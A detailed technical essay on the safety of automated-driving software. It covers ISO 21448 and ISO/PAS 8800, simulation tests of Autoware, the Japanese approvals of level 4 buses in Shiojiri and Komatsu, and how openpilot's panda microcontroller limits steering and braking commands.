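Apex.AI and Red Hat set out to show that their software meets its requirements, even when something around it fails. For a kernel or a message-passing component, that covers most of what can go wrong. Driving software also has to interpret traffic, and it can mistake a person pushing a bicycle for a road sign even when every sensor, chip and line of code works as designed.

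ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers this risk. Safety of the intended functionality, or SOTIF, is the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards caused by "functional insufficiencies". An insufficiency arises when engineers leave a situation out of their description of what the car should do, or when the sensors or algorithms are not good enough to fulfil a sound description.

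When a car fails to brake for a pedestrian, the cause determines which field covers the failure. If the camera's processor crashed, the failure belongs to functional safety. If the camera worked but low sun washed out the picture, it belongs to SOTIF. If an attacker fed the car a false picture, it belongs to cybersecurity, which ISO excludes from the SOTIF standard. The remedy also depends on the cause. A backup processor protects against a crash but not against glare, because both processors receive the same washed-out picture.

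According to *Triggering Conditions Analysis and Use Case for Validation of ADAS/ADS Functions* (2023), a SOTIF team identifies hazards much as it would for functional safety but does not assign them ASILs. Instead, the team has to argue that the remaining risk is low enough. The standard suggests 16 methods for evaluating that risk, as *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) notes, but leaves the team to set the figures.

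### Triggering conditions and misuse

A functional insufficiency can go unnoticed for years until it is exposed by a triggering condition, a specific circumstance that sets off a reaction in the system and leads to hazardous behaviour. When a car misses an object, the triggering condition includes the object itself and, according to *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023), whatever else kept the system from detecting it, such as bad weather or an unusual appearance. For example, a system that can detect people in fog and people in grey coats may still miss a person wearing a grey coat in fog.

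In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026), Liu, Wang and colleagues at the University of Michigan had Autoware.Universe, the latest version of Autoware, drive laps of a simulated town. While turning left on a green light, the software stopped in the intersection and blocked the traffic behind it. It was giving way to a car that faced a red light on the crossing road. Autoware's prediction module ignores traffic lights, so it predicted that the other car would drive straight through. No part had broken, and Autoware's manual already listed the limitation.

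SOTIF also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, meaning use that the manufacturer did not intend but could expect, such as a driver reading messages while a level 2 system steers. Developers have to plan for this, perhaps with a camera that checks where the driver is looking. ISO excludes "feature abuse", which it defines as deliberate actions that clearly violate the intended use. *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2019), the withdrawn predecessor of the current ISO standard, counted intentional alteration of the system as feature abuse. On that reading, the developers of an open-source driving system need not analyse what happens when someone else rewrites its code or retrains its network. That work falls to the person making the change, who may not know about ISO 21448.

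### Shrinking the hazardous areas

ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios into four areas, according to whether they cause hazardous behaviour and whether the team knows about them. Each area requires different work.

| | Causes no hazardous behaviour | Causes hazardous behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Known to the team | Retest after changes | Improve the system, or keep it out of such situations |
| Unknown to the team | Nothing urgent | Search by driving and simulation, and estimate how much risk is left |

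A test that uncovers a hazardous scenario moves it from the unknown row to the known one, and fixing the system moves it to the harmless column. Liu and colleagues found such a scenario in a small roundabout. A car edged into Autoware's path as it entered, and Autoware planned a way round it and then got stuck. This happened only when the two cars were in particular positions, so a list of standard scenarios would probably have missed it. The researchers reported the problem and Autoware's developers fixed it. Testers searching for unknown scenarios cannot choose which kind of problem they will find, and this one was caused by a software error, which would also concern a functional-safety engineer.

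A team can also restrict the operational design domain, for example by keeping the car off the road in fog. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) notes, citing the standard, that the size of an area represents the number of scenarios in it, not their risk. One common and deadly scenario can add more risk than a thousand rare ones. The team must therefore evaluate the known scenarios explicitly and use statistical testing to show that the unknown ones add acceptably little risk.

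### A neural network has no wrong line

Suppose a pedestrian-detection network was trained on labelled pictures, few of which included wheelchair users, and on the road it misses a man in a wheelchair. The code that runs the network did the arithmetic correctly, the weights are the ones that training produced, and the requirement to detect pedestrians was right, so there is no line of code to correct. Under ISO 21448 this is a performance insufficiency, with the wheelchair as the triggering condition. Functional safety still covers the chip, the code that runs the network and any corruption of the weights in memory, but most of what can go wrong with the network itself falls under ISO 21448.

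In their Gothenburg master's thesis, *Safe AI Compliance in CI/CD for Software-Defined Vehicles*, Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld (2026) argue that the older standards assume a fixed relationship between code and behaviour. They cite a 2023 robotaxi incident in San Francisco in which the technical investigation found no hardware or software failure.

ISO published a specification for such cases, ISO/PAS 8800, in 2024. It complements ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 and contains 49 mandatory requirements. A development team following it starts with the safety requirements that the vehicle's design assigns to the AI system, refines them, then builds, trains and verifies the system. The team maintains a safety argument throughout and returns to earlier steps if the argument no longer holds, including after the car is on the road. Its term for the central problem is "output insufficiency", a dangerous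 wrong output caused by how people trained or specified the model, not by a bug.

ISO/PAS 8800's biggest addition to the older standards is a set of requirements for data quality, because examples determine much of a neural network's behavior, as written instructions do in ordinary software. The makers of the pedestrian detector would need to show, for instance, that their pictures include wheelchair users, darkness and rain, that the labels are correct, and that they did not test the network on pictures it had trained on. If they discover a gap late, they have to collect new data, retrain and verify again, which Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld point out takes far more time and money than rewriting code. A company that downloads a trained network without its data can test the network but cannot show that the data meets these requirements.

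Few companies seem ready to follow the specification, and no law requires them to have a formal process for doing so. The two researchers interviewed twelve practitioners and found people who knew the specification but hardly any organisation with such a process.

### Autoware against a careful driver

Duong Dinh Tran and two colleagues at the Japan Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (JAIST) tested Autoware for insufficiencies of this kind, as JAIST describes in *New Verification Framework Uncovers Safety Lapses in Self-Driving System Autoware* (2025). They used scenarios from a Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association safety standard, which vary in the shape of the road, the positions of nearby cars and how those cars disturb traffic. In a cut-in, a car from the next lane moves in just ahead. In a cut-out, the car ahead swerves away and reveals a stopped one. In the deceleration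 scenario, the car ahead brakes hard.

The standard also requires a driving system to perform at least as well as a computer model of a competent and careful driver. The team scripted each scenario in a simulator and recorded every car's movements and Autoware's internal plans. A separate program then checked the recordings against formal safety rules.

Autoware crashed in some situations where the careful driver would have avoided a crash, mostly at high speed or when another car moved sideways quickly. Tran's project page, *Autoware Safety Analysis in cutin, cutout, and deceleration scenarios*, describes one cut-in. Autoware is driving at 30 km/h when a car 11 metres ahead in the next lane, doing 10 km/h, starts to move over at 1.6 m/s. The gap closes at 5.6 m/s, so Autoware has two seconds. If it brakes at once, it needs to decelerate at only 1.4 m/s², which passengers would barely notice.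 After a delay of one second it needs 2.8 m/s², and after a second and a half 5.8 m/s², which is hard braking.

Autoware hit the car. JAIST attributes many of these crashes to Autoware predicting slow, gradual lane changes, which made it brake late when another driver moved fast. Its braking may also have been too weak to recover. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes a crash from earlier Michigan tests in which avoiding the collision required a deceleration of more than 4.3 m/s², but Autoware peaked at 3 m/s².

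Autoware generally did better with lidar (laser sensors that measure distance) alone than with lidar and cameras together. The researchers suspect that errors in the learned camera detection carried through to the rest of the system. In one deceleration test at 20 km/h, Autoware crashed only when the cameras were on.

JAIST's release and Tran's page give examples but not the number of runs, so they show that Autoware can fall short of the careful driver but not how often. The cut-out and deceleration tests were also harsher than Autoware's usual driving. Autoware tends to keep a longer gap than the standard prescribes, so the researchers placed the other vehicle closer at the start of the manoeuvre.

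The careful driver is also an imperfect benchmark. It is one of two models of human drivers in a United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping. *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval* reports a test of both on 38 real near-crashes in which another vehicle cut in. One model braked later than the human drivers had and crashed in three cases where they had not. A system that fails to match a benchmark is more worrying if the benchmark is too lenient.

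Liu and colleagues tested a wider range of abilities and found larger problems. They gave Autoware 14 tasks, each with dozens of cases run three times, and a single collision meant failing the task. Autoware passed six. When a pedestrian crossed away from a crosswalk, 79% of the cases ended in a collision. On the simulated laps, Autoware crashed about three times per thousand miles, roughly a thousand times the rate for human drivers in Michigan. The researchers gave the software the exact position of every road user, so none of these crashes came from perception errors.

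### How many miles are enough

Autoware had no collisions in 108 runs of the Michigan cut-in test, but at 95% confidence, up to 2.8% of such cut-ins could still end in a crash. This limit comes from the formula behind the proven-in-use hours. Showing with 70% confidence that the true failure rate is below r per mile takes 1.2/r miles without a failure, and 95% confidence takes 3/r. The formula also works for runs in place of miles, so 108 clean runs give a limit of 3/108. The real uncertainty is larger because the 108 runs were three repeats of 36 cases.

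Deaths are much rarer than crashes, so testing for them takes many more miles. In the mid-2010s, the US had about 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. Dividing 3 by that rate gives a requirement of 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 500 cars, each covering 50,000 miles a year, would take 11 years to drive that far. If one person died along the way, the requirement would rise to about 435 million miles. Meeting it would show only that the system is no deadlier than the average driver, an average that includes drunk drivers.

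Driving exposes a poor system quickly, but it takes a very long time to prove that a system is good. At the crash rate Liu and colleagues measured, Autoware would have its first crash after about 330 miles on average.

To test over fewer miles, the Michigan team made dangerous behaviour more common in the simulation than on real roads and then corrected for it. If simulated drivers run red lights a thousand times as often as real ones, each resulting crash counts as a thousandth of a crash. This let the researchers estimate a crash rate from about 3,500 laps. The method depends on simulated drivers behaving like real ones. The team checked this by comparing crash rates, which were 2.93 per million miles in the simulation and 3.00 in Michigan's records.

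### After retraining

If the developers retrain the network on new data, the strict view is that the 275 million miles are evidence only about the network that drove them, because the retrained network may be better on average but worse at spotting cyclists at dusk. Monthly retraining would then cause the same problem that weekly releases cause for a proven-in-use argument. In the fleet of 500 cars, each version would collect less than 1% of the 275 million miles.

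Freedom from interference can let a carmaker update the music player and keep its evidence about the kernel. It doesn't help inside a neural network, because retraining can change every weight.

Safety evidence also applies only within the operational design domain where it was gathered. Liu and colleagues tested on city streets with a 30 mph limit in dry daylight, and JAIST tested on roads without intersections. Neither result is evidence that the software can drive safely in snow. Governments have approved buses that run Autoware, but each approval covers only specific conditions.

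The cut-in results are hard to generalize across software versions or test set-ups. Autoware failed the task in Michigan's 2025 results and passed it in the October 2026 results, but the number of cases had fallen from 46 to 36, so the pass alone does not show that the software improved. JAIST's crashes came from a different simulator, with simulated sensors instead of exact positions. The overall crash rate also varied with the set-up. *TeraSim* (2025) reported 4.16 crashes per thousand miles in an earlier round of simulation, about 2,000 times the human rate by its own baseline.

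Developers object that they do not start from scratch. In the slides *scenario_simulator_v2*, Kataoka, an engineer at TIER IV, one of Autoware's main developers, presents scenario tests as a way to catch regressions, which are things that stopped working after a software change. Autoware's documentation also describes random tests and a tool that replays recorded drives. Developers can run a new network through the whole test library overnight.

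The arithmetic partly supports them. Suppose a car meets a dangerous situation once every thousand miles. If a new network handles 275,000 of these in simulation without a failure, the rule of three gives the same assurance as 275 million miles of driving, even if every failure would kill somebody. That much computing is affordable.

But the sum works only if the simulated situations match fatal ones in kind and proportion. A library holds the scenarios the team already knows about, while the new network may have its own unknown hazardous scenarios. Replays are also limited because, once the new network brakes earlier than the old one did, the recording no longer shows how the driver behind would have reacted. Jaradnaparatana, Sriarunothai and colleagues (2024) simulated scenarios from a safety analysis of Autoware and found gaps between the results they expected from the analysis and those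 in the simulator.

Regression tests can therefore show that the new network does no worse than the old one on the tested scenarios. That justifies putting the new network in a few cars and watching them closely, but not adding the old network's miles to the new one's. ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 both call for monitoring after release. An outsider who retrains an open-source driving network can make the same comparison with Autoware's public tools, but usually has no fleet to accumulate new miles.

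## How vehicles running Autoware have been approved

Japanese authorities have approved buses that run Autoware to drive on public roads with nobody in the driver's seat, although Autoware crashed in both the JAIST and Michigan simulations. They approved each bus service separately, without deciding whether Autoware is safe in general.

Shinpei Kato and colleagues at Nagoya University released Autoware in 2015. It runs on ROS and divides driving among modules. The sensing module cleans data from lidar, cameras and other sensors, and the localisation module estimates the vehicle's position on a detailed 3D map. Perception detects nearby road users and predicts their movements, planning chooses a path and a speed, and control turns the plan into steering and braking commands.

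Kato founded TIER IV in December 2015 to build products on this software. Toyota bought a minority stake in June 2026, as Vimal (2026) reports in *Toyota backs Tier IV in level 4 autonomous vehicle push*. In 2018 TIER IV set up the Autoware Foundation, which oversees the project. Organisations in the top two membership levels appoint the voting members of its steering committee. Under the Autoware Foundation's *Charter* (2018), last updated in November 2026, this committee sets the strategy for safety, security and regulatory requirements. The charter does not make anyone responsible for certifying a release.

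According to an article on the Autoware Foundation's website, Autoware is widely used for prototypes and for tests in constrained settings, but it has no pre-certification for functional safety in mass production and no "regulatory compliance for regular road use". Anyone who wants to put it on the road has to do the remaining safety and compliance work, and TIER IV did much of it for the Japanese buses. TIER IV sells AI Pilot, a system that combines Autoware with sensors, a computer and an in-vehicle information system.

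### Two permissions

A level 4 service in Japan needs permission under two laws, according to *Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), a guide by the law firm City-Yuwa Partners. One of them, the Road Transport Vehicle Act, covers the vehicle. The transport ministry checks the automated driving equipment against technical standards and attaches conditions on location, weather, speed and other factors. These conditions make the operational design domain legally binding, and they can be very narrow. The first level 3 car sold in Japan could drive itself only on divided highways, in good weather and in traffic moving below 30 km/h.

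The Road Traffic Act covers the operation. Since April 2023, a level 4 operator has needed a permit from the prefecture's public safety commission, the civilian body that oversees the local police. The commission considers five points:

- whether the vehicle can drive at level 4
- whether the operator's plan stays within the vehicle's conditions
- whether the staff can carry out their duties
- whether the service would seriously disrupt other traffic
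- whether it would benefit local residents

The operator must also appoint a trained supervisor, who either rides in the vehicle or monitors it remotely. The supervisor does not need a driving licence, because the Act does not count level 4 operation as driving. However, the supervisor must step in when the system cannot handle a situation, such as a police officer directing traffic by hand. After an accident, the supervisor takes on the driver's usual duties, such as reporting it. The vehicle's owner must keep the driving system's records for six months, and the police can require the manufacturer to make encrypted records readable.

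Both laws also restrict later changes. An operator must get permission again before altering its plan, and so must a company before sending a large wireless update to the driving equipment. A bus company therefore cannot simply install each new Autoware release as it comes out.

### The Shiojiri bus

Shiojiri is a city of about 65,000 people in Nagano Prefecture. Its bus received the two permissions about ten weeks apart. The details come from the notice *Approval of an Automated Vehicle (Level 4)* (2024), issued by the transport ministry's regional bureau for Hokuriku-Shinetsu, and from the Nagano Public Safety Commission's permit notice (2025).

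| | Vehicle approval | Operation permit |
|---|---|---|
| Date | October 31, 2024 | January 9, 2025 |
| Granted by | Transport bureau | Public safety commission |
| Granted to | TIER IV | Shiojiri City Promotion Corporation, the local operator |
| Route | About 1.2 km between the station and the city hall | About 460 m from the station to the city hall |
| Conditions | Fixed route, at most 35 km/h | 9 a.m. to 5 p.m., rain or snow below 30 mm an hour, visibility above 80 m, no ice |

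TIER IV called this the first level 4 certification in Japan for speeds up to 35 km/h on public roads shared with pedestrians and general traffic.

The commission's evidence was mostly about the place and the people. It counted about 216 vehicles a day at the station and 126 at the city hall, and considered neither figure high. Trials had run since 2020 without an accident caused by the automated vehicle. Local people had learned to recognise the bus and seldom parked in its way. The supervisor would ride on board and could move the bus out of the way manually if the system stopped.

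The commission relied on the transport bureau's view of the technology. The bureau had looked through the application documents and found no particular doubts about the installed equipment. The mayor vouched for the benefit to residents, partly because local people make the 3D maps and have trained as operators. Neither the bureau's notice nor the commission's permit mentions ISO 26262 or an ASIL.

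The choice of route reduces some of the risk. One of JAIST's simulated cut-in crashes happened at only 30 km/h, within the bus's limit. The permitted stretch in Shiojiri has one lane in each direction, so a car has no neighbouring lane to cut in from. Anyone running the same software on a wider road would need another way to deal with cut-ins.

The bus drove the 460 m to the city hall at level 4 and came back at level 2, according to *Transforming Regional Transport through Automated Driving*, a presentation by Shiojiri official Ota (2026). The same bus with the same equipment could legally drive itself to the city hall but needed a driver on the way back. From May 2025 the city ran it on a longer route of about 5.5 km with a driver at the wheel, according to Honda's article on the Shiojiri project (2025). Shiojiri hopes to run regular level 4 services on two routes in fiscal 2027, which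 begins in April.

### The Komatsu bus

In Komatsu, Japan, buses run between the railway station and the airport. The service has carried paying passengers year-round at level 2 since March 2024, and has more than 20,000 passengers a year.

The city of Komatsu's *Initiatives in Fiscal 2024* (2025) describes how the project gathered evidence for level 4. The team adjusted the driving system and its sensors, then test-drove the route with the level 4 software. A working group reviewed the safety of the equipment and advised the team to go ahead on most of the route after an additional safety evaluation. The plan also included tests by a public testing body before the two legal steps.

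The team left out a stretch on the way to the station, which in SOTIF terms restricted the operational design domain. On that stretch, the bus would have had to change lanes and then turn right across two lanes of oncoming traffic, where cars typically travel at 59 km/h. The transport bureau approved the vehicle on March 28, 2025, for about 7.5 km of the route.

A year later the service was still running at level 2. According to Komatsu (2026), the city had replaced both of its buses with the newest model and was test-driving them. Although the city already had an approval, it was having to go through the approval process again for the new buses, this time aiming to cover the whole route.

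One bus hit a kerb at Komatsu station on May 13, 2026, while steering itself at level 2. It had no passengers, and the driver was unhurt. The city stopped using that bus, and investigators analysed its logs and inspected the steering system from the wheel to the tyres. They re-enacted the run at the depot and then at the station before the city published its report on the accident (2026) in July. An open-source project could not easily carry out such an investigation for its users, because it has neither their vehicles nor their logs.

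The insurer Sompo Japan is a partner in both projects, and Japanese law requires insurance for motor vehicles, including self-driving ones. Whether the operator, TIER IV or an outside programmer should bear the cost of an accident is a separate question, and officials have been discussing liability rules for automated driving.

### What another user inherits

The city of Fukui planned to run TIER IV's Minibus 2.0 on a 6.1 km loop from the end of October to late November 2026. TIER IV's slides from May list a level 4 approval for this model, but not where it applies. Yet *Fukui Automated Driving Introduction Project*, the city's own plan, describes 2026 as a year of preparation. The project has to test the technology on Fukui's roads, work out the safety requirements, and prepare the bus company's safety organisation before it seeks approval for a level 4 service in fiscal 2027.

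Fukui gets its bus and software from the company that already went through the procedure in Shiojiri and Komatsu. Someone who downloads Autoware from its public repository gets no such help, and no approval or permit comes with the code. The vehicle approval applies to a particular vehicle with its sensors and conditions, and the permit is issued to an operator with a plan.

Much of the code is the same everywhere, but some hazards exist only at one location. TIER IV described one near Shiojiri station in the Cabinet Office's working-group minutes (2026). Japanese law requires a vehicle turning left to keep to the left edge of the road. Local drivers heading for the station ignore this and turn straight into the second lane, because they need to turn right soon afterwards. An automated bus that obeys the law has to change lanes twice in a short distance, which other drivers do not expect,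 so the risk of a collision goes up. A reviewer reading Autoware's planning code would have no reason to suspect this problem.

The method of getting approved is easier to share. TIER IV received its first level 4 approval in October 2023, for a road inside a logistics park in Sagamihara. drone.jp, a Japanese technology site, reported that the company promised to publish all the processes and designs behind the approval. Another developer can follow the same steps and reuse some of the documents, but still has to produce evidence for its own vehicle and route.

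A suspected fault in one vehicle can affect other operators of the same system. The Machine Record, a website that catalogues machine accidents, reports that a Minibus 2.0 hit a kerb in Tokyo in February 2026 with two passengers on board. The metropolitan government could not say whether the bus had been in automated or manual mode, but it postponed a separate bus trial because it used the same type of system.

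Approving one route at a time also limits how fast anyone can expand. The Kanto transport bureau's *Approval of an Automated Vehicle (Level 4)* (2026), granted in March 2026 for a bus from another maker, covers only a 200 m route in the city of Hitachiota, at no more than 18 km/h. TIER IV expects to work on level 4 services in dozens of places in 2027. In *Tier IV Eyes 30 Pct Global Share in Level 4 Self-Driving* (2026), an interview by the news agency Jiji Press, Kato set a goal of 30% of the world market for level 4 software in the 2030s.

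A new United Nations regulation, which countries agreed in June 2026, may help with scale. It should take effect around January 2027. According to a summary by Japan's transport ministry, the manufacturer must present a safety case to the authorities, show that it has a safety management system, and monitor its vehicles after they go on sale. The regulation also requires the vehicle to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver.

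This moves the burden towards the manufacturer, which suits a company like TIER IV better than a group of volunteers. The Autoware Foundation could publish a template safety case, but it does not build the buses and could not monitor them after sale, so a company would still have to present the case as its own.

### Learned planners and Alpamayo

The systems TIER IV has put on the market so far use neural networks for perception and hand-written rules for most of the rest. In its May 2026 slides for the same government working group, the company says the rules make it easier to argue that the system is safe, because the design is clear and the behaviour is reproducible. It plans to introduce learned planning from 2027, on Minibus 2.0 and other vehicles. End-to-end systems, in which one network does everything from reading the sensors to controlling the vehicle, would follow from 2028.

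The public code is now ahead of the software on the buses. End-to-end models have been available through Autoware since 2025. TIER IV (2026) announced in March that it had developed new AI-based software for level 4 driving, also available through Autoware, which carmakers can use with TIER IV's machine-learning platform.

TIER IV's slides also list Alpamayo-R1 among the models it works with. NVIDIA developed this network, which has about 10 billion parameters and downloadable weights. Models of this kind start from a large language model, compute driving outputs from sensor data, and need a very powerful computer in the car. They can also give a reason for what they do, which could help an investigator after a crash. However, the reason is another output of the network and may not describe what caused the decision.

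TIER IV calls end-to-end networks black boxes whose safety is hard to argue for by conventional engineering methods. Its product manager, Iida, told the working group that separate networks for perception and planning are better for driverless public transport. That design lets developers examine each network and add rule-based safety functions. He thought end-to-end systems suited cars that a driver still supervises.

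Turing, a Japanese company that has worked on end-to-end driving since its founding in 2021, disagreed. It showed the group a video of its car driving through Tokyo's crowded Ginza district with no human intervention. Its representative, Tokuchi, argued that systems assembled from modules handle such streets only at enormous cost. He wanted regulators to judge every system by whether it drives like a competent, careful human who obeys the law. That would be a fair test of the result, but a video of one successful drive is weak evidence that a system passes it. The government's Digital Agency also expects end-to-end driving to become the core technology, and said Japan needs new ways to evaluate its safety.

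Iida also argued that the two kinds of development differ little legally. Developers either write rules to meet the requirements or collect data that meet them and train a network on the data. The argument is reasonable for the duty to obey traffic law, which is the same either way, but less convincing for proving compliance. An engineer can show an official the rule that makes a bus keep left, but a training set full of correct left turns does not guarantee that the network will make the next one correctly.

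Autoware's Apache 2.0 licence does not cover the Alpamayo weights, which NVIDIA releases under its own terms. NVIDIA first released them for non-commercial use only, so a bus company charging fares would have needed different terms. NVIDIA also warned in the model card, the document that accompanies the weights, that the model had not gone through automotive-grade validation and was not a complete driving system.

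Even with a suitable licence, the company would have only the model card's warning and no safety manual like Apex.AI's. It would have to test the network on its own route. It would also struggle to meet the data requirements of ISO/PAS 8800, because another company chose the training data.

If the model were fine-tuned for a Japanese route and updated wirelessly, it would also be hard to judge whether the update was large enough to need permission, because even a short training run can change every weight.

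## Keeping safety functions separate from the learned model

Engineers can avoid some of the problems that retraining causes by leaving the neural network out of the safety argument. The network proposes what the machine should do, and a safety layer, which is a small program or device, checks each proposal against fixed limits before it reaches the steering or brakes. Engineers then need strong evidence only for the safety layer. Filters that screen a language model's answers use a similar idea.

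Certifying only the safety limits can save a lot of money. Apex.AI paid over $75 a line to certify its fork of ROS 2. At that rate, certifying 2,000 lines of limits would cost about $150,000, compared with $75 million for a million lines of driving software. But the engineers also have to show that the unverified driving software cannot disable the verified limits.

### Freedom from interference

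Red Hat claims this property, called freedom from interference, for its kernel. Under ISO 26262, it means that no failure in one part of a system can spread to another part and make it violate a safety requirement. A team that cannot show this has to develop all the parts to the strictest ASIL among them.

Suppose a path-planning program and a steering limiter share one computer, and the limiter keeps its maximum torque, 3 newton-metres, in memory. A bug makes the planner write past the end of a list and replace the 3 with 300. The limiter's code is still correct and would still pass its tests, but it now lets almost any command through.

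To rule this out, engineers list the ways one part could disturb another, add a protection against each, and then deliberately cause the fault to test the protection. *Functional Safety Software Implementation for ROS-Based Airside AVs*, a set of engineering notes on driverless airport vehicles, applies the method to ROS. The planner could corrupt the limiter's memory, so the two should run as separate processes, which the operating system keeps out of each other's memory. The planner could also use up the processor's time, so engineers reserve a share for the limiter. Messages could arrive damaged or go missing, so each carries a checksum and a sequence number. The original ROS provides no such isolation by itself, and all its programs depend on a single master process.

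Putting the limiter on a separate processor with its own memory solves the first two problems, since the limiter keeps running at its normal speed if the main computer crashes or gets stuck in an endless loop. Engineers still have to check the messages between the processors and anything the two share, such as a power supply or a sensor. Even complete isolation doesn't protect against a well-formed but unsafe command, which the limits have to catch.

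### The panda in openpilot

openpilot relies on a separate processor, a microcontroller that comma.ai calls the panda. The neural network runs on the main computer of a device behind the windscreen, and the panda sits between that computer and the car's internal network, over which the car's own controllers exchange messages. It works as follows:

1. The panda starts in a silent mode and sends the car nothing.
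2. openpilot identifies the car and selects the safety mode for it, a set of rules on which messages may pass and within what limits.
3. The driver switches on cruise control, and the panda sets a variable called "controls_allowed" to true.
4. The neural network chooses a path, and other openpilot code turns the path into steering and speed messages.
5. The panda checks each message against the rules and drops any that breaks them.
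6. When the driver brakes or cancels cruise control, the panda sets the variable to false and drops control messages until the driver switches on again.

These rules implement two requirements from comma.ai's *Safety* documentation page. The driver must always be able to retake control immediately, and the car must not change its path too quickly for the driver to react.

comma.ai tests the panda's rules much more strictly than most open-source code. According to the readme file of *opendbc*, the project that contains them, the tests run every line of the safety code and cover each supported car variant. The company also plants small errors in the code, for instance by turning "greater than" into "less than", to see whether the tests notice. *openpilot 0.11*, the notes for a 2026 release, describes a new tool that cut this check from 45 minutes to 30 seconds. Since each rule compares a number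 with a threshold, the tests need to try only values close to the threshold. Running every line is still a weaker criterion than the one Apex.AI met, and no outside assessor has certified the result.

The hardware is not ASIL D either, although a fault in power steering can warrant that rating. openpilot therefore relies on the carmaker's own protection. It sends only the steering messages designed for the factory lane-keeping system, and the car's steering unit limits the torque it applies in response. Many cars also accept other messages that allow far more torque for parking, and a program can use them on a motorway by sending the steering unit a false signal that the car is moving at walking pace. When comma.ai's engineers tried this with a Toyota Prius on a closed airstrip, one of them expected the car to flip.

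Part of openpilot's safety case depends on the carmaker's evidence. The steering unit's engineers presumably assumed that commands would come from the factory camera, and comma.ai has no agreement with them and no safety manual listing their assumptions.

comma.ai can replace the neural network without changing the safety evidence for the panda, because the panda's thresholds work the same way whatever the network outputs. The 2026 release introduced a driving network trained entirely inside a simulator that is itself a neural network with about two billion parameters. A change like that would be very hard to justify in a safety argument that depended on the driving network's behaviour.

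### How much time the steering limit gives the driver

comma.ai takes its steering limit from ISO 11270, the standard for lane-keeping systems, and says that it allows the car to move 1 m sideways in 0.9 seconds at full effort. For constant acceleration the distance is ½at², so the sideways acceleration is 2 × 1 / 0.9², or about 2.5 m/s².

A car 1.8 m wide in the middle of a 3.7 m lane has just under a metre of room on each side. If the network steers as hard as the panda allows, the car reaches the line in about 0.9 seconds, moving sideways at 2.2 m/s. A driver who starts to correct at that moment, steering equally hard, needs another 0.9 seconds and another metre to stop the drift. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react will already be 2.8 m off course. The panda's limit is adequate for a driver who has their hands on the wheel and is watching the road.

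Setting such a limit also takes some care, because the same steering angle produces more sideways acceleration at higher speeds. Following a curve with a 450 m radius requires 0.5 m/s² of sideways acceleration at 15 m/s and 2 m/s² at 30 m/s. *openpilot 0.9.9* (2025) describes how comma.ai rebuilt the rules for cars that accept a steering angle as a command, starting with Teslas, so that the maximum sideways acceleration is the same at every speed.

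### A stopped car 100 metres ahead

The panda also limits braking. comma.ai's safety requirement is a maximum deceleration of 3.5 m/s², which comes from ISO 15622, the standard for adaptive cruise control. openpilot's published code uses that limit for Toyota cars but allows 4 m/s² for General Motors cars, with a comment that the car may need the extra braking downhill and that the average over two seconds should stay within 3.5. In some cars openpilot only steers, and the factory system does the braking.

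Suppose a car is travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) when openpilot first detects a stopped car 100 m ahead. The stopping distance is v²/2a.

| Who brakes | Deceleration | Distance needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| openpilot, Toyota limit | 3.5 m/s² | 129 m | Hits the car at 51 km/h |
| openpilot, General Motors limit | 4 m/s² | 113 m | Hits the car at 36 km/h |
| An alert driver, after 1.4 seconds | 8 m/s² | 98 m | Stops just short |

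These figures apply if openpilot brakes fully at once on a dry road. At the lower limit, it could stop within 100 m from speeds up to about 95 km/h.

Raising the limit to 8 m/s² would prevent this crash but cause others. comma.ai warns on its *Limitations* page that openpilot sometimes brakes when it should not, and lists bridges and large metal plates among the things that can confuse it. Suppose it brakes for a bridge while another car is 30 m behind, and that car's driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 8 m/s². If openpilot brakes at 3.5 m/s², the gap shrinks to about 23 m and the cars do not collide. If it brakes at 8 m/s², the following car hits it at a closing speed of 43 km/h.

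The panda cannot choose between the two limits as the situation requires, because it has no view of the road. It receives the braking command as a number, which is the same whether the car is braking hard for a bridge or for a lorry. A safety layer of this kind can only stop wrong actions, so if the network overlooks the stopped car and sends no braking command, the panda will not brake.

The missing action therefore has to be improved through training. For *openpilot 0.10* (2025), comma.ai found that its training process had been excluding 78% of low-speed frames when teaching the network to detect the car ahead, and cut the figure to 52%. It tested the resulting network on 25 simulated approaches to a stopped car. This is a sensible way to develop the network, but it provides much weaker evidence than the panda's tests, which cover each rule completely.

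### Is doing nothing always safe?

comma.ai's answer is that the driver must brake. In its blog post *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model*, the company states that in a level 2 system "doing nothing is always a safe option", and that none of openpilot's functional safety depends on the neural network.

This reasoning is coherent because a level 2 driver watches the road and has working brakes and steering, so if openpilot stops working, the driver still has an ordinary car. The danger comes from actions the driver cannot overcome in time, and the panda blocks those. comma.ai treats every other failure as a matter of quality, or QM under ISO 26262. The industry broadly agrees. ISO's abstract for the lane-keeping standard, *Intelligent transport systems* (2014), leaves responsibility for safe operation with the driver at all times. Tesla's *Limitations and Warnings* and Volvo Cars' *Pilot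 Assist conditions and limitations* both warn that the cars may not brake for stationary vehicles when travelling at high speed.

Going silent can itself cause a sudden change in steering. On a bend that takes 2 m/s² of sideways acceleration, a car whose steering instantly straightens runs a metre wide in one second. comma.ai anticipated this in 2018, when it required that a driver have at least a second to react if the steering assistance vanished in a turn. A modest steering limit also helps, because openpilot can only take away as much steering as it was allowed to supply.

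The objection that openpilot changes how people drive is harder to answer. A driver who has watched it brake smoothly for a hundred traffic queues will probably wait a little longer before braking for the next one. In the example above, the driver had about 1.4 seconds to spare, and the car travels 15 m in each extra half-second. A better network could make this worse, because drivers would get less practice and have more reason to trust the system.

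comma.ai tries to keep drivers attentive with a camera that watches them and warnings that escalate. This monitoring runs outside the panda, and the company tells people who modify openpilot not to change it. The company also makes an attentive driver its first principle, so even by its own account, the claim that functional safety needs nothing outside the panda is too strong. comma.ai concedes that the monitoring cannot always tell when a driver is tired or distracted.

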